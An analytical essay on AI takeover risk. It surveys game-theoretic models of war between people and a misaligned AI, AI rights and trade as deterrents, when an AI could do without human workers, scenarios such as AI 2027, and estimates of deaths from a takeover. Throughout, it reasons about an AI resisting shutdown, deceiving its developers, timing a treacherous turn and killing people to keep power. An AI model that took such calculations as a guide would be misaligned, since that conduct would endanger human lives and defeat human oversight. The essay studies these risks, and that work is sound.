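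Countries find such signals in obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. These work partly because each side has something similar to protect. An AI may have no civilians or cities that people could offer to spare in exchange for their own. This part of Goldstein's argument bears most directly on mass killing, because it explains how a conflict that began over an off-switch might escalate. But some symmetry probably remains, because an AI would have data centres it wanted to keep. Goldstein mentions a proposal to match each human city with a particular cluster of computers, so that both sides know in advance what they would lose by attacking.

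### Rights and trade

Salib and Goldstein begin with present law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. They model people and the AI as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side chooses whether to attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

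Threatening to punish the AI would not help, since it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be deleted might help a little, but people would be tempted to withdraw it once it became burdensome, and the AI would know this. People could instead go on making the AI work for them while treating it well enough that it preferred this to rebelling. This would be stable only if the AI got more than the 1,000 it would get from a fight and people got more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. There is enough if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

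Their own proposal is to let AI systems trade. A contract in which people and an AI agreed not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left to hear the case. But courts could enforce a contract to exchange computing time for a vaccine formula. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. The AI would also need the right to own what it earned and to sue people who harmed it, or its contracts would be worth very little.

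In the bargaining model, trade raises c and d, because whoever starts a fight gives up all future trade. In the earlier example, where p rises to 0.95, trade worth another 15 units to the two sides together would make a lasting deal possible.

There is some evidence that trade has this effect among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. All of this evidence concerns human groups whose relative strength was changing far more slowly than an AI's might.

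Their arithmetic also ignores discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, and attacking remains better. A one-in-a-thousand chance at each trade that the relationship will end has the same effect. These numbers are illustrative, and real trades might be worth far more, but trade will keep the peace only if both sides are patient and expect the relationship to last.

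A bigger problem is that the reward for attacking stays at 5,000 however rich the two sides become, although trade would presumably increase what a winner could seize. An AI could also trade peacefully until it was strong enough to win easily, and then attack. To reduce this danger, Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves, and they suggest laws, with severe penalties, against buying weapons or political influence. The threat of losing its property might deter an AI that had some, but not if it expected to win. Salib and Goldstein also accept that rights would make no difference to a system so powerful that it had nothing to fear or gain from people.

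Even if trade would leave both sides better off than fighting, they could still end up fighting, because each wants to trade if it expects the other to trade but wants to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that law can help, because changing it would be a public and fairly demanding way for people to show that they meant to cooperate.

To prevent war, Goldstein also suggests better tests of what AI systems can do, which would reduce disagreement about p, and limits on how quickly they improve, which would stop p from rising so fast. The limits seem more important, because people and an AI that agreed on p would still face the commitment problem.

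### Whether people would have anything to sell

Trade protects people only while they have something the AI wants. At first they would have land, energy and computers, but they could sell those only once. After that they would have only their labour to sell, which an AI might be able to replace with something better.

Salib and Goldstein answer with the principle of comparative advantage: you can gain by trading with someone who is worse than you at everything. They imagine a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but she hires the accountant because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

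Salib and Goldstein take their application of comparative advantage to AI from Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), a post in his economics newsletter, Noahpinion. A very capable AI might be so good at its most valuable work that it would rather pay people to do the rest. This depends on what limits the AI's own work. People do not need advanced chips to live, so an AI that was short of chips could gain by paying people to look after its machines. But people do need energy, so an AI that was short of energy would do a job itself if it could do it with less energy than a person needs. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

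Comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage that anyone could live on. Suppose a job takes a person a day and an AI an hour on one chip. If the best alternative use of that hour is worth $2, the AI will pay the person no more than about $2 for the day, so the person cannot afford to eat even though they have a comparative advantage in the job. If the hour were worth $200, the person would do well, but the AI would then have a good reason to make more chips, which would lower the value of an hour on each one.

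*Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the same point about ordinary employment. People could keep a comparative advantage in only a few tasks, at a fraction of today's wages, and the theory would still be correct. A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* goes further, arguing that if AI can do everything people do with fewer physical resources, it would make more sense to get rid of the people and use the resources that had kept them alive to produce more AI labour. In a Noahpinion repost of the original article two years later, Smith stressed that he had claimed plentiful, well-paid work was possible, and that many readers had thought he meant it was certain.

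A worker's wage roughly measures what the AI would lose if the worker were gone. Labour worth $2 a day adds almost nothing to c. So if wages fell too low to live on, people would lose their livelihood and much of their protection from attack at the same time.

### Whether a cleverer AI would choose peace

Smith also has an argument for coexistence that doesn't depend on jobs. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), he argues that an AI able to rewrite its own goals would have no use for unlimited land, water or energy, because it could make itself content with less. He sees a similar trend in rich countries, where consumption of goods has levelled off. But he thinks there are limits to how much anyone can know about this, and in *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025) he compares the question to ants five million years ago asking what humans would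 one day do to their anthills.

However, an AI that could rewrite its goals might not want to, for the same reason it might resist retraining. Even a contented AI might need people not to switch it off. Smith's argument is therefore a fairly good answer to the fear that an AI would take everything, but a much weaker one to the fear that it would attack people to stop them from interfering. An AI with modest needs would be easier to satisfy in a bargain, but it would still have to trust people to keep their side.

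Noahpinion explained in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, written in early 2026, why he had become more worried. Three years earlier he had argued that language models could not destroy humanity because they could only talk to people. He had not foreseen that they would also write software with little human involvement. His greatest fear now is that people will misuse AI to cause a catastrophe. But he still thinks that a very advanced AI, able to run the physical world, would itself regard peaceful coexistence as "a better long-term bet than genocide". His reason is that cleverer people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. He expects people to lose control eventually, and hopes that AI systems will look after them.

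Kiel Brennan-Marquez, also an optimist, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Animals of different species often live alongside each other in these ways. But very few can switch each other off, and none can build a rival to the other, so they do not face the commitment problem in the form that people and an AI would.

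The tendency of richer societies to be peaceful is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is strongest among countries that would suffer badly in a war with each other. Smith himself compares an AI that no longer needed people to the European settlers who conquered Native American societies. The settlers came from the richer societies, and in many places they had traded with their neighbours for generations before driving them out.

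## When an AI would no longer need people

An AI system runs on chips in a data centre, where people keep the power on, replace broken parts and install new chips made by other people. If all those people died, the system would soon stop working. The fourth premise, that an AI can do without people, is therefore a claim about whether mines, factories and power stations can run without human workers, as well as about how clever the AI is.

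### What the AI would have to maintain

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone for when AI could do without people. AI systems would reach it only if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every person had died. She prefers this milestone to "artificial general intelligence", which is so vaguely defined that people disagree about whether it already exists.

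Just to stay switched on, AI systems would have to run the power stations and the grid, and maintain the buildings that house their chips. They would do this through robots, which wear out, so they would also have to make new robots. Making more copies of themselves might be easy at first, because more efficient software would let more copies run on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, the robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations.

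In the longer run, the systems would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require scientific knowledge that people do not have. She wrote that AI systems at the time clearly lacked the necessary abilities.

An AI might not need to be able to last indefinitely without people before it could kill everyone and still achieve its goal. If it could finish the goal in ten years, it would need to last only ten years. Most of the argument concerns open-ended goals, however, and for those "indefinitely" is about the right standard.

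An AI might be able to do all this work before it was actually doing it. It might know how to run a power station, for example, while people still ran every one. If those people died, it would have to build and deploy robots before the grid failed. Cotra thinks it might struggle to do this, though it might find a creative solution. She expects the gap between ability and use to be short, because automation would deliver chips sooner and at lower cost. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether the few people still working could be replaced, and an AI might be just as unsure.

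Cotra chose this milestone partly because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. But they could take over earlier, and might then become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed, so Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions.

### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, disagree about how soon a self-sufficient AI population could exist. Cotra thinks one might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

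Lee's view comes largely from watching robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Their maker, Starship, has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no major breakthrough. Lee suspects that they needed more engineering and human maintenance than was first apparent, and that profits were thin. Similarly, he says Waymo's driverless cars work but will take years to replace most taxis.

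#### Hands and repair

Humanoid robots can already walk, see and pick things up, but they are not yet very useful, and Cotra and Lee disagree about why. Lee blames their bodies, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Dancing is hard for people but fairly easy for a robot. Picking up something fragile is harder for a robot because it requires exactly the right amount of force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack sensors that could record what a hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot's sense of touch. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as driverless cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that see less well than people do.

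Cotra thinks the main obstacle is more likely to be the robots' software. If she is right, progress could be sudden, because better software could make every existing robot more useful. She would like to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, robots have poor hands only because good ones are not yet profitable, and the cost might fall as manufacturers gain experience.

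Lee's other main doubt is about repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Good hands and reliability can partly substitute for each other. Lee grants that cheap, dependable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people had fitted bigger knobs to the world's machines.

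#### Scale

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human-like abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is under way, but said that reliability improves less predictably. Waymo's software was handling 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, and it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent.

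Production of humanoid robots has grown quickly in 2026. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the year's total to more than 38,000, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *The global humanoid robot index* by HumanoidMegaHub, a site that follows the industry. Those figures imply an average of about 11,000 a quarter in the first half of the year.

If manufacturers made 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled their output every year, by the end of 2036 they would have made about 100 million, the lower of Lee's two figures. They would make about 51 million of those in 2036 alone. But if each robot lasted only a week, only about a million would be working at any one time that year. So steady doubling would roughly fit Cotra's forecast, but only if the robots were durable.

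The work robots do also matters. HumanoidMegaHub attributes most of the third quarter's growth to theme parks, shops and public venues, where a robot learns little about maintaining a power grid. *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese company's claim that it made its second 5,000 robots in two weeks, but those are consumer products. Industrial companies are more cautious. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) describes a warehouse project that will take four years and depends on successful trials.

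Lee expects factories to prefer specialised machines, with people carrying parts to them and fixing them when they break. A machine bolted to the floor may do 95 to 99 percent of a job, which makes it worth hiring someone to do the rest. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) puts the number of factory robots at five million, about a hundred times a year's output of humanoids at the 2026 rate. Lee would see rapid growth in general-purpose humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. By that test, the 2026 figures are slight evidence for Cotra's view, although most of the growth is in places where failures do little harm.

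#### Tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. AI systems would face the same difficulty if nobody had taught them these skills.

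Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems will also be better at working things out by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from their mistakes. Lee wondered how profitable automating a chip factory would be, since the salaries it saved might not amount to much. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories, because AI companies want more chips than Taiwan's manufacturers can supply. Lee agreed that people would push for this.

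It is less clear that anyone would make the same effort for every mine and parts supplier a chip factory depends on. When Collier raised this problem, Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do such work. She expects physical work to be automated in the same way as mental work. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess separately, and much broader training later produced systems that could write essays, hold conversations and write code. Her forecast for the whole supply chain therefore depends heavily on general-purpose robots, the technology Lee doubts most.

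AI could also bypass today's robots by inventing a quite different technology, perhaps much smaller machines that copy themselves. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a very low probability on this. Lee accepts that enough clever AI systems would probably work something out, but thinks it could take decades. He compares the human body to a bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody is close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can also land on a branch.

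### An AI that needs only some people

Cotra also asked Lee about an easier milestone, an AI population that needs only a thousand people. These people would do unskilled physical work, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AIs could direct them. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people would refuse to take part.

Lee does not think that a thousand people would be nearly enough. If they were, he argues, the AI could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. The jobs that robots cannot do are also scattered around the world. People climb telephone poles, crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables and work in mines. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, even if robots do 99 percent of the work there. Lee guesses that the AI would need tens of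 millions of people, though he is unsure. Cotra finds it plausible that a future AI population could manage with millions of robots and only thousands of people.

Cotra also guesses that the AI systems that exist now need tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain, work out how many people could die without affecting the AI, and track how that number changes. If the number of people an AI needed fell to thousands or hundreds, it could coerce a small group or find willing defectors. The AI would then have less to lose from fighting, long before it became fully self-sufficient, and in some versions of the bargaining model that potential loss kept the peace.

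Tens of millions of people is roughly 1 percent of the world's population or less, so an AI's dependence on people would directly protect very few of them. It would also protect others indirectly, because essential workers need food, medicine and the products of many other industries, and would probably stop work if most of the people around them died. It is unclear how many more people this would protect, but an AI might still be able to kill a large part of humanity before it was self-sufficient.

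### Killing everyone too soon

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues in a blog post that an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would also destroy itself. The post responds to Yudkowsky's 2022 comparison of defeat by a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts accepts that people could lose this way but points out that both sides can lose a conflict. Power plants need human staff and spare parts. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that run AI last only about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each stage involves only a few companies, in different parts of the world, whose expertise other organisations have found hard to copy.

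A clever enough AI might be able to rebuild all of this alone. AI Impacts agrees that it potentially could, but says an AI that had not tested its skills would be risking its whole future on them. Even perfect robot hands would not guarantee that it had those skills, since most people have good hands and still find particular skills hard to learn.

Whether an AI would take this gamble depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. In the earlier model of the treacherous turn, an AI acts only if its chance of success is greater than 1 − p, where p is the chance that people override it anyway. An AI that means to kill everyone needs two things to go right. Let w be the chance that it succeeds in killing them, and r the chance that it can then keep itself going. It tries only if

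w × r > 1 − p.

Suppose that w is 0.95. If p is 0.1, r has to be above about 0.95, so the AI needs to be nearly certain that it can rebuild. If p is 0.8, because its developers are about to replace it, r only has to be above about 0.21. AI Impacts's argument is therefore strong for an AI that can safely wait, and weaker for one that expects to be shut down soon. Even the second AI would have a reason to prefer a plan that left the power workers alive, because that plan would not depend on r.

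An AI could raise r by practising first. AI Impacts replies that people would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid, even if they couldn't tell whether a very clever AI was lying about its goals. This is a good answer if the AI has to practise in secret, but if Cotra is right about the incentives, companies would be paying for AI systems to learn exactly these jobs, and nobody would find the practice suspicious.

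An AI might also enslave or persuade the people whose skills it needs, and kill people only after it had acquired those skills itself. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small, selected group, because the people with the skills are numerous and live all over the world. Lee made the same point about the mine in Chile. The plan would become easier as the number of essential people fell.

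Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek power or resources, which weakens the usual argument that it would kill people. But it concedes that some people commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar. An AI could also be wrong about r. It might kill everyone, confident that it could manage alone, and then break down a year later. Its need for people would not protect them if it misjudged that need. Most of the argument assumes that the AI plans carefully, and neither possibility fits that assumption.

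A commenter on the post agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but thought the post made the AI's position look worse than it was. The commenter complained that the post left out some obvious partial solutions because it was written without imagining being an AI that wanted to solve these problems.

### Rebuilding from what people left behind

Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), discussed some of those solutions. The essay describes a scenario in which a small team builds a system that becomes superintelligent within days, weeks or months and needs very little computing power. One critic objected that the robots and solar-powered chips such a system might use would fail within weeks or months without modern industry to support them. If an AI took over before automating the economy, the critic expected it to need at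 least 300 to 3,000 years to start robot production, because it would have little computing power and the easily accessible resources would be gone.

A defender of the scenario replied with a thought experiment. Everyone on Earth has died, and one AI remains. It is as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and runs on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. It collects more chips and panels to run more copies of itself, and its robots build more robots from spare parts. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and the defender had read that GPUs can last for decades, far longer than AI Impacts assumes. That would give the AI the long time it would need to learn to make chips.

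The critic answered that the power grid would collapse within days, leaving the AI without electricity after two weeks at most. The defender replied that the solar panel was there so that the AI would not need a grid. The critic, who had missed this, then conceded that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and with difficulty.

The defender also doubted that the AI would have to recreate today's chip industry, which companies have designed to keep costs low rather than to be simple. An AI in no hurry could use a much slower method that needs far simpler machines, and compensate by building millions of them. This partly answers Lee's point about tacit knowledge. The AI would not need to know what the engineers in Taiwan know, but it would still have to learn how to make the simpler method work, and no one has tried to build a chip industry that way.

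The concession depends on two assumptions. The first is that one chip can run a mind as good as a very clever person's. The critic expected that the first AI systems able to transform the world would need much more computing power, and a system that needs a whole data centre cannot run on one solar panel. The second is that the AI already has robots good enough to repair each other and build more, which is what Cotra and Lee disagree about. The defender notes that students have built clumsy remote-controlled robots for $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal. Repairing another robot from scavenged parts is much harder than cooking.

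If both assumptions hold, an AI could be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense while people still ran almost the entire economy, because her definition concerns what would happen if they all died. After that, the AI would have to learn to make chips before the existing ones wore out. It would have about six years on AI Impacts' figure and perhaps thirty on the defender's, so its survival could depend on which figure is right.

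Both sides of the discussion thought AI takeover was possible, but they disagreed about how long people would have to notice it coming. The critic thought it would be hard for an AI to automate enough of the economy to stop needing people, and easy by comparison to kill them. Automation takes time, during which people can still catch a misaligned system and shut it down.

### The order of events in two scenarios

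In two widely read scenarios, the AI does not kill everyone while it still needs them, but the first mass deaths come at very different points. In *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote with four co-authors, people hand the economy over to AI voluntarily. In the "race" ending, one of two, the United States and China deploy superintelligent AI as fast as they can. In 2028 the AI is still directing human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, much as in Cotra's easier milestone. By the end of that year its factories are making a million robots a month. By late 2029 people realise that they are obsolete in all but a few niche industries, and in mid-2030 the AI kills them.

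*AI 2027* attributes the delay to the AI's caution. The AI can improve its odds by gathering more power, so it waits longer than people would expect, and they trust it more with each week that passes without trouble. The pace of robot production is a weaker part of the scenario. A million robots a month is nearly 200 times the rate at which manufacturers shipped humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, although the scenario counts robots of all kinds. *AI 2027* argues that a superintelligence could convert existing factories even faster than governments did in the Second World War. If production were much slower, events could still happen in the same order, because the AI could wait longer.

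In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a pandemic comes much earlier. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, an AI called Sable secretly causes the pandemic while it still depends on human technology and labour. Within six months a tenth of the world's population is dead, and the shortage of workers ends resistance to automation. Factories begin making humanoid robots to replace the lost workers. The survivors, whose numbers keep falling, run the infrastructure alongside the machines. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns how to improve itself safely and becomes superintelligent, and the remaining people die only after that.

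Sable does not kill everyone at the start because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains, it could not survive once people stopped maintaining the data centres. That is the AI Impacts argument, and Yudkowsky's own story now respects it. (The earlier remark about everyone falling dead at once described how complete a defeat would be, and did not say when an AI would choose to inflict it.)

The reviewer, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027* and finds the book's story needlessly dramatic. He thinks an AI would not have to seize control of the economy, because people would hand it over for ordinary commercial reasons. This is a fair criticism, especially of the early pandemic. If its developers were already automating everything, a misaligned AI would gain only a little time by causing a disaster, and would risk being discovered and damaging the industries it depended on. The early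 pandemic makes more sense if people are resisting automation or are close to building a rival AI, and in the book the threat of rivals does help push Sable towards it.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the story as a forecast. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, warns that each choice in a scenario can look plausible while the whole sequence remains very unlikely. In another note on the site, they say they tried to depict an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. They think the ending is much easier to predict than the path to it. The two scenarios therefore show how their authors reason about an AI's dependence on people, but they are not independent evidence that an AI would behave this way.

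The stories also differ in why people die. Sable's early pandemic comes closest to killing people to remove resistance. It is meant to weaken human control, but it has to leave enough people alive to keep the machines running. People are hardly a threat to either AI by the time it can do without them. In *AI 2027*, most people would not resist, and the AI kills them because they are in the way of its expansion. In the book, Sable probably kills the last survivors deliberately, though they might instead die from the heat of its power plants.

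## Whether a takeover would kill people or spare them

Misaligned AI systems that had taken over and could manage without people might kill everyone, some people or no one. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, guesses that a takeover would kill about 50 percent of people and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent.

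The 50 percent is the *expected* share of people killed, which is the average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An equal chance that everyone dies or nobody does would give 50 percent, and so would the certain death of half of humanity. Both of Greenblatt's figures assume that a takeover happens, so they are not estimates of how likely one is.

He defines a takeover to exclude cases where AI systems gain power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deals. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them against their will into someone completely different, or replaces them with a computer copy of their brain (an "upload") that they would object to on reflection.

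### Three ways a takeover could kill

Greenblatt thinks people could die for three reasons. Killing them might help the AI win or keep power. The AI's industry might make the Earth unliveable, for example by boiling the oceans. Or the AI might want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounted to killing them.

An AI could kill people to keep power, or its factories could overheat the planet and kill people as a side effect. An AI with an active wish to kill would be different from both because the deaths would be one of its goals.

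Greenblatt considers such a wish unlikely. People feature heavily in an AI's training, so it could end up with strange preferences about them in particular. But he expects that an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably come to care about something less specific than what happens to the people alive at the time. Some other powerful system might also pay the AI to harm people in order to carry out a threat. He puts the chance that an active wish to kill causes mass death at 8 percent, including a 4 percent chance of extinction.

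### Why a weaker AI may have more reason to kill

It is natural to assume that the more powerful an AI is, the more likely it is to kill people. If it kills in order to win, the opposite may be true. Suppose an AI would win with probability a if it spared people and b if it killed most of them. Let k be the value it puts on their survival, as a fraction of everything it could gain by winning. Ignoring the chance that people survive an attempt to kill them, it prefers to kill them only if

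b − a > k.

A fairly weak AI might raise its chance of winning from 70 to 80 percent by killing people. It would spare them only if it valued their survival at a tenth or more of everything it could gain. An overwhelmingly powerful AI is almost certain to win anyway. If killing people would improve its chances by less than one in a billion, it would spare them even if it valued their survival at only a billionth of what it could gain.

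Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, makes a similar point in the comments on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). A weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, then carry out the threat. It might also find it hard to be sure that people were harmless without killing them. But he argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to make it extremely unlikely that people would ever seriously inconvenience it.

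Greenblatt adds that an AI might win only partial power and then kill most people to protect that power. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Having many misaligned AI systems in different situations would make it more likely that at least one stood to gain from mass death.

However, an AI weak enough to be threatened by people may also be too weak to survive without them. The danger that it would kill people to win is greatest when it can run its own supply chain but could still lose a war against them. That situation might not last long, and it might never occur.

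Greenblatt also compares a takeover to a coup. Coups usually kill a small share of a country's people, and plotters often do best by avoiding bloodshed. A critic replied that plotters want a population to rule, while an AI might not. Greenblatt answered that human plotters don't always need one either, since countries that get their income from minerals need very few of their citizens. He added that an AI could build up power gradually, as in *AI 2027*, where killing many people early would only have provoked a stronger response. And it isn't clear how much an AI would gain by killing 90 percent of people instead of 30 percent.

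### Control without killing

An AI could also deal with resistance by disempowering people and leaving them alive. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that it could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, using a modest amount of energy even compared with what a human body uses. Soares thinks it would be much easier to kill people than to build a monitoring system that works while clever people are trying to defeat it.

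Soares is probably right about which option is easier, but an AI with nearly all the world's resources doesn't need to choose the easiest one. The guards would also be copies of systems it already had. His objection is more persuasive for the weaker AI, whose control is incomplete.

Another commenter proposed that the AI could destroy human technology instead of killing people. People are biologically much the same as they were 200,000 years ago, and without machines, eight billion of them would not build a rival superintelligence any time soon. But the commenter admitted that this might kill most people anyway, because they depend on a global supply chain to stay alive. To avoid those deaths, the AI would also have to keep people fed.

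An AI may also gain something from restraint. Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people might let it keep human allies, who could be useful during a transition.

### How little it would cost to spare people

After a takeover, an AI might want to build as much as possible as quickly as possible. Greenblatt thinks this would eventually kill everyone if the AI had no motive at all to prevent those deaths. Christiano thinks it's more plausible that people would die from a ruined climate than from the AI enclosing the sun.

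For the AI, the main drawback of sparing people would be delay. Nearly all the resources it could ever use are in other galaxies, and the expansion of the universe is carrying some of them out of reach. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well below a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually use. As a rough illustration, if those resources shrank at a steady rate to nothing over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose about one part in 120 billion.

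Christiano's own guess is between a billionth and a trillionth. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

A very small concern for people could therefore stop an AI from killing them through expansion, but it would do almost nothing to stop an AI from killing them to win power. In the earlier example, killing people raised the AI's chance of winning by a tenth, which is a hundred million times the billionth it might lose by slowing its factories.

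An AI could also spare people without sparing the Earth. It could build at full speed until it was able to make shelters, pause to move everyone into them, and then boil the oceans. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would take more of the AI's resources than this, but still probably less than a billionth of them. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

#### Whether a low price is enough

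Yudkowsky has argued that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would leave people alone simply because space is large. But Greenblatt and Christiano already agree that the AI would need some motive to spare people. They think a tiny motive might be enough, and that the AI might well have one.

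A critic of Greenblatt raised a harder problem, which is that the AI may have a better use for whatever it would give up to preserve the Earth, even if that were one galaxy out of a billion it could have. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches instead of setting aside 1 percent for apples.

Greenblatt replied that an AI could care about people in different ways. It might be willing to give up a billionth of its resources to avoid killing them, however much it could do with that billionth. Or it might merely prefer a universe with people in it, other things being equal, and since other things never are equal, that preference wouldn't protect anyone. He accepted that an AI which cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to spare the people already using some of it. But he noted that even people with fairly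 utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

The critic's objection seems right about the weaker kind of preference. An AI's "slight concern" for people protects them only if it limits what the AI will do to them or leads it to reserve a small share of its resources for them. We don't know how often training would produce either kind of concern.

#### When slight concern would fail

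Greenblatt describes three situations in which even the right kind of slight concern for people would not be enough for an AI to spare them. In one of them, the AI is impatient and cares much more about a month's delay than about one part in a million. But an impatient AI would have less reason to attempt a slow takeover and would be more willing to accept a deal from people.

Several AI systems might also be competing with each other. If they share the universe peacefully, a few days' delay to spare people would barely reduce what each one gets, but during a war it could lose one of them a large part of its share. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doubts that such contests would last long, because he finds it more plausible that one AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage.

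Finally, an AI willing to spare people might never get round to it. People and organisations are very bad at pursuing minor goals unrelated to their main work, even when these would take few resources. An AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better, but Greenblatt thinks it could still neglect such goals.

### Where some concern for people might come from

#### Traces of training

Christiano thinks an AI could easily come to care slightly about people, because minds form preferences messily. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we know of, and he estimates that they would devote more than a millionth of their resources to the interests of weaker creatures. AI systems also learn from human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well. He thinks someone could reasonably put the chance that an AI would care slightly about people as low as 50 percent, but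 not as low as 10 percent.

Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem" (getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend). A language model can learn to predict what a caring person would write without caring itself. Soares expects that anything the AI did care about would only tend to accompany human welfare, and that a powerful AI would produce that thing without the welfare. For example, an AI that liked to hear people say they were happy might build something that said so more often.

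He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like people. But he expects the AI to replace people with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing them. Horses survived the invention of the car, though in much smaller numbers, partly because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that could build whatever it liked might prefer something else to people.

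Christiano replies that helping someone doesn't require a perfect theory of what is good for them. If you try to help some creatures and they find your help as bad as being murdered, you normally try something else. During that exchange, Soares moved a little towards thinking that an AI might keep existing people alive but warp them.

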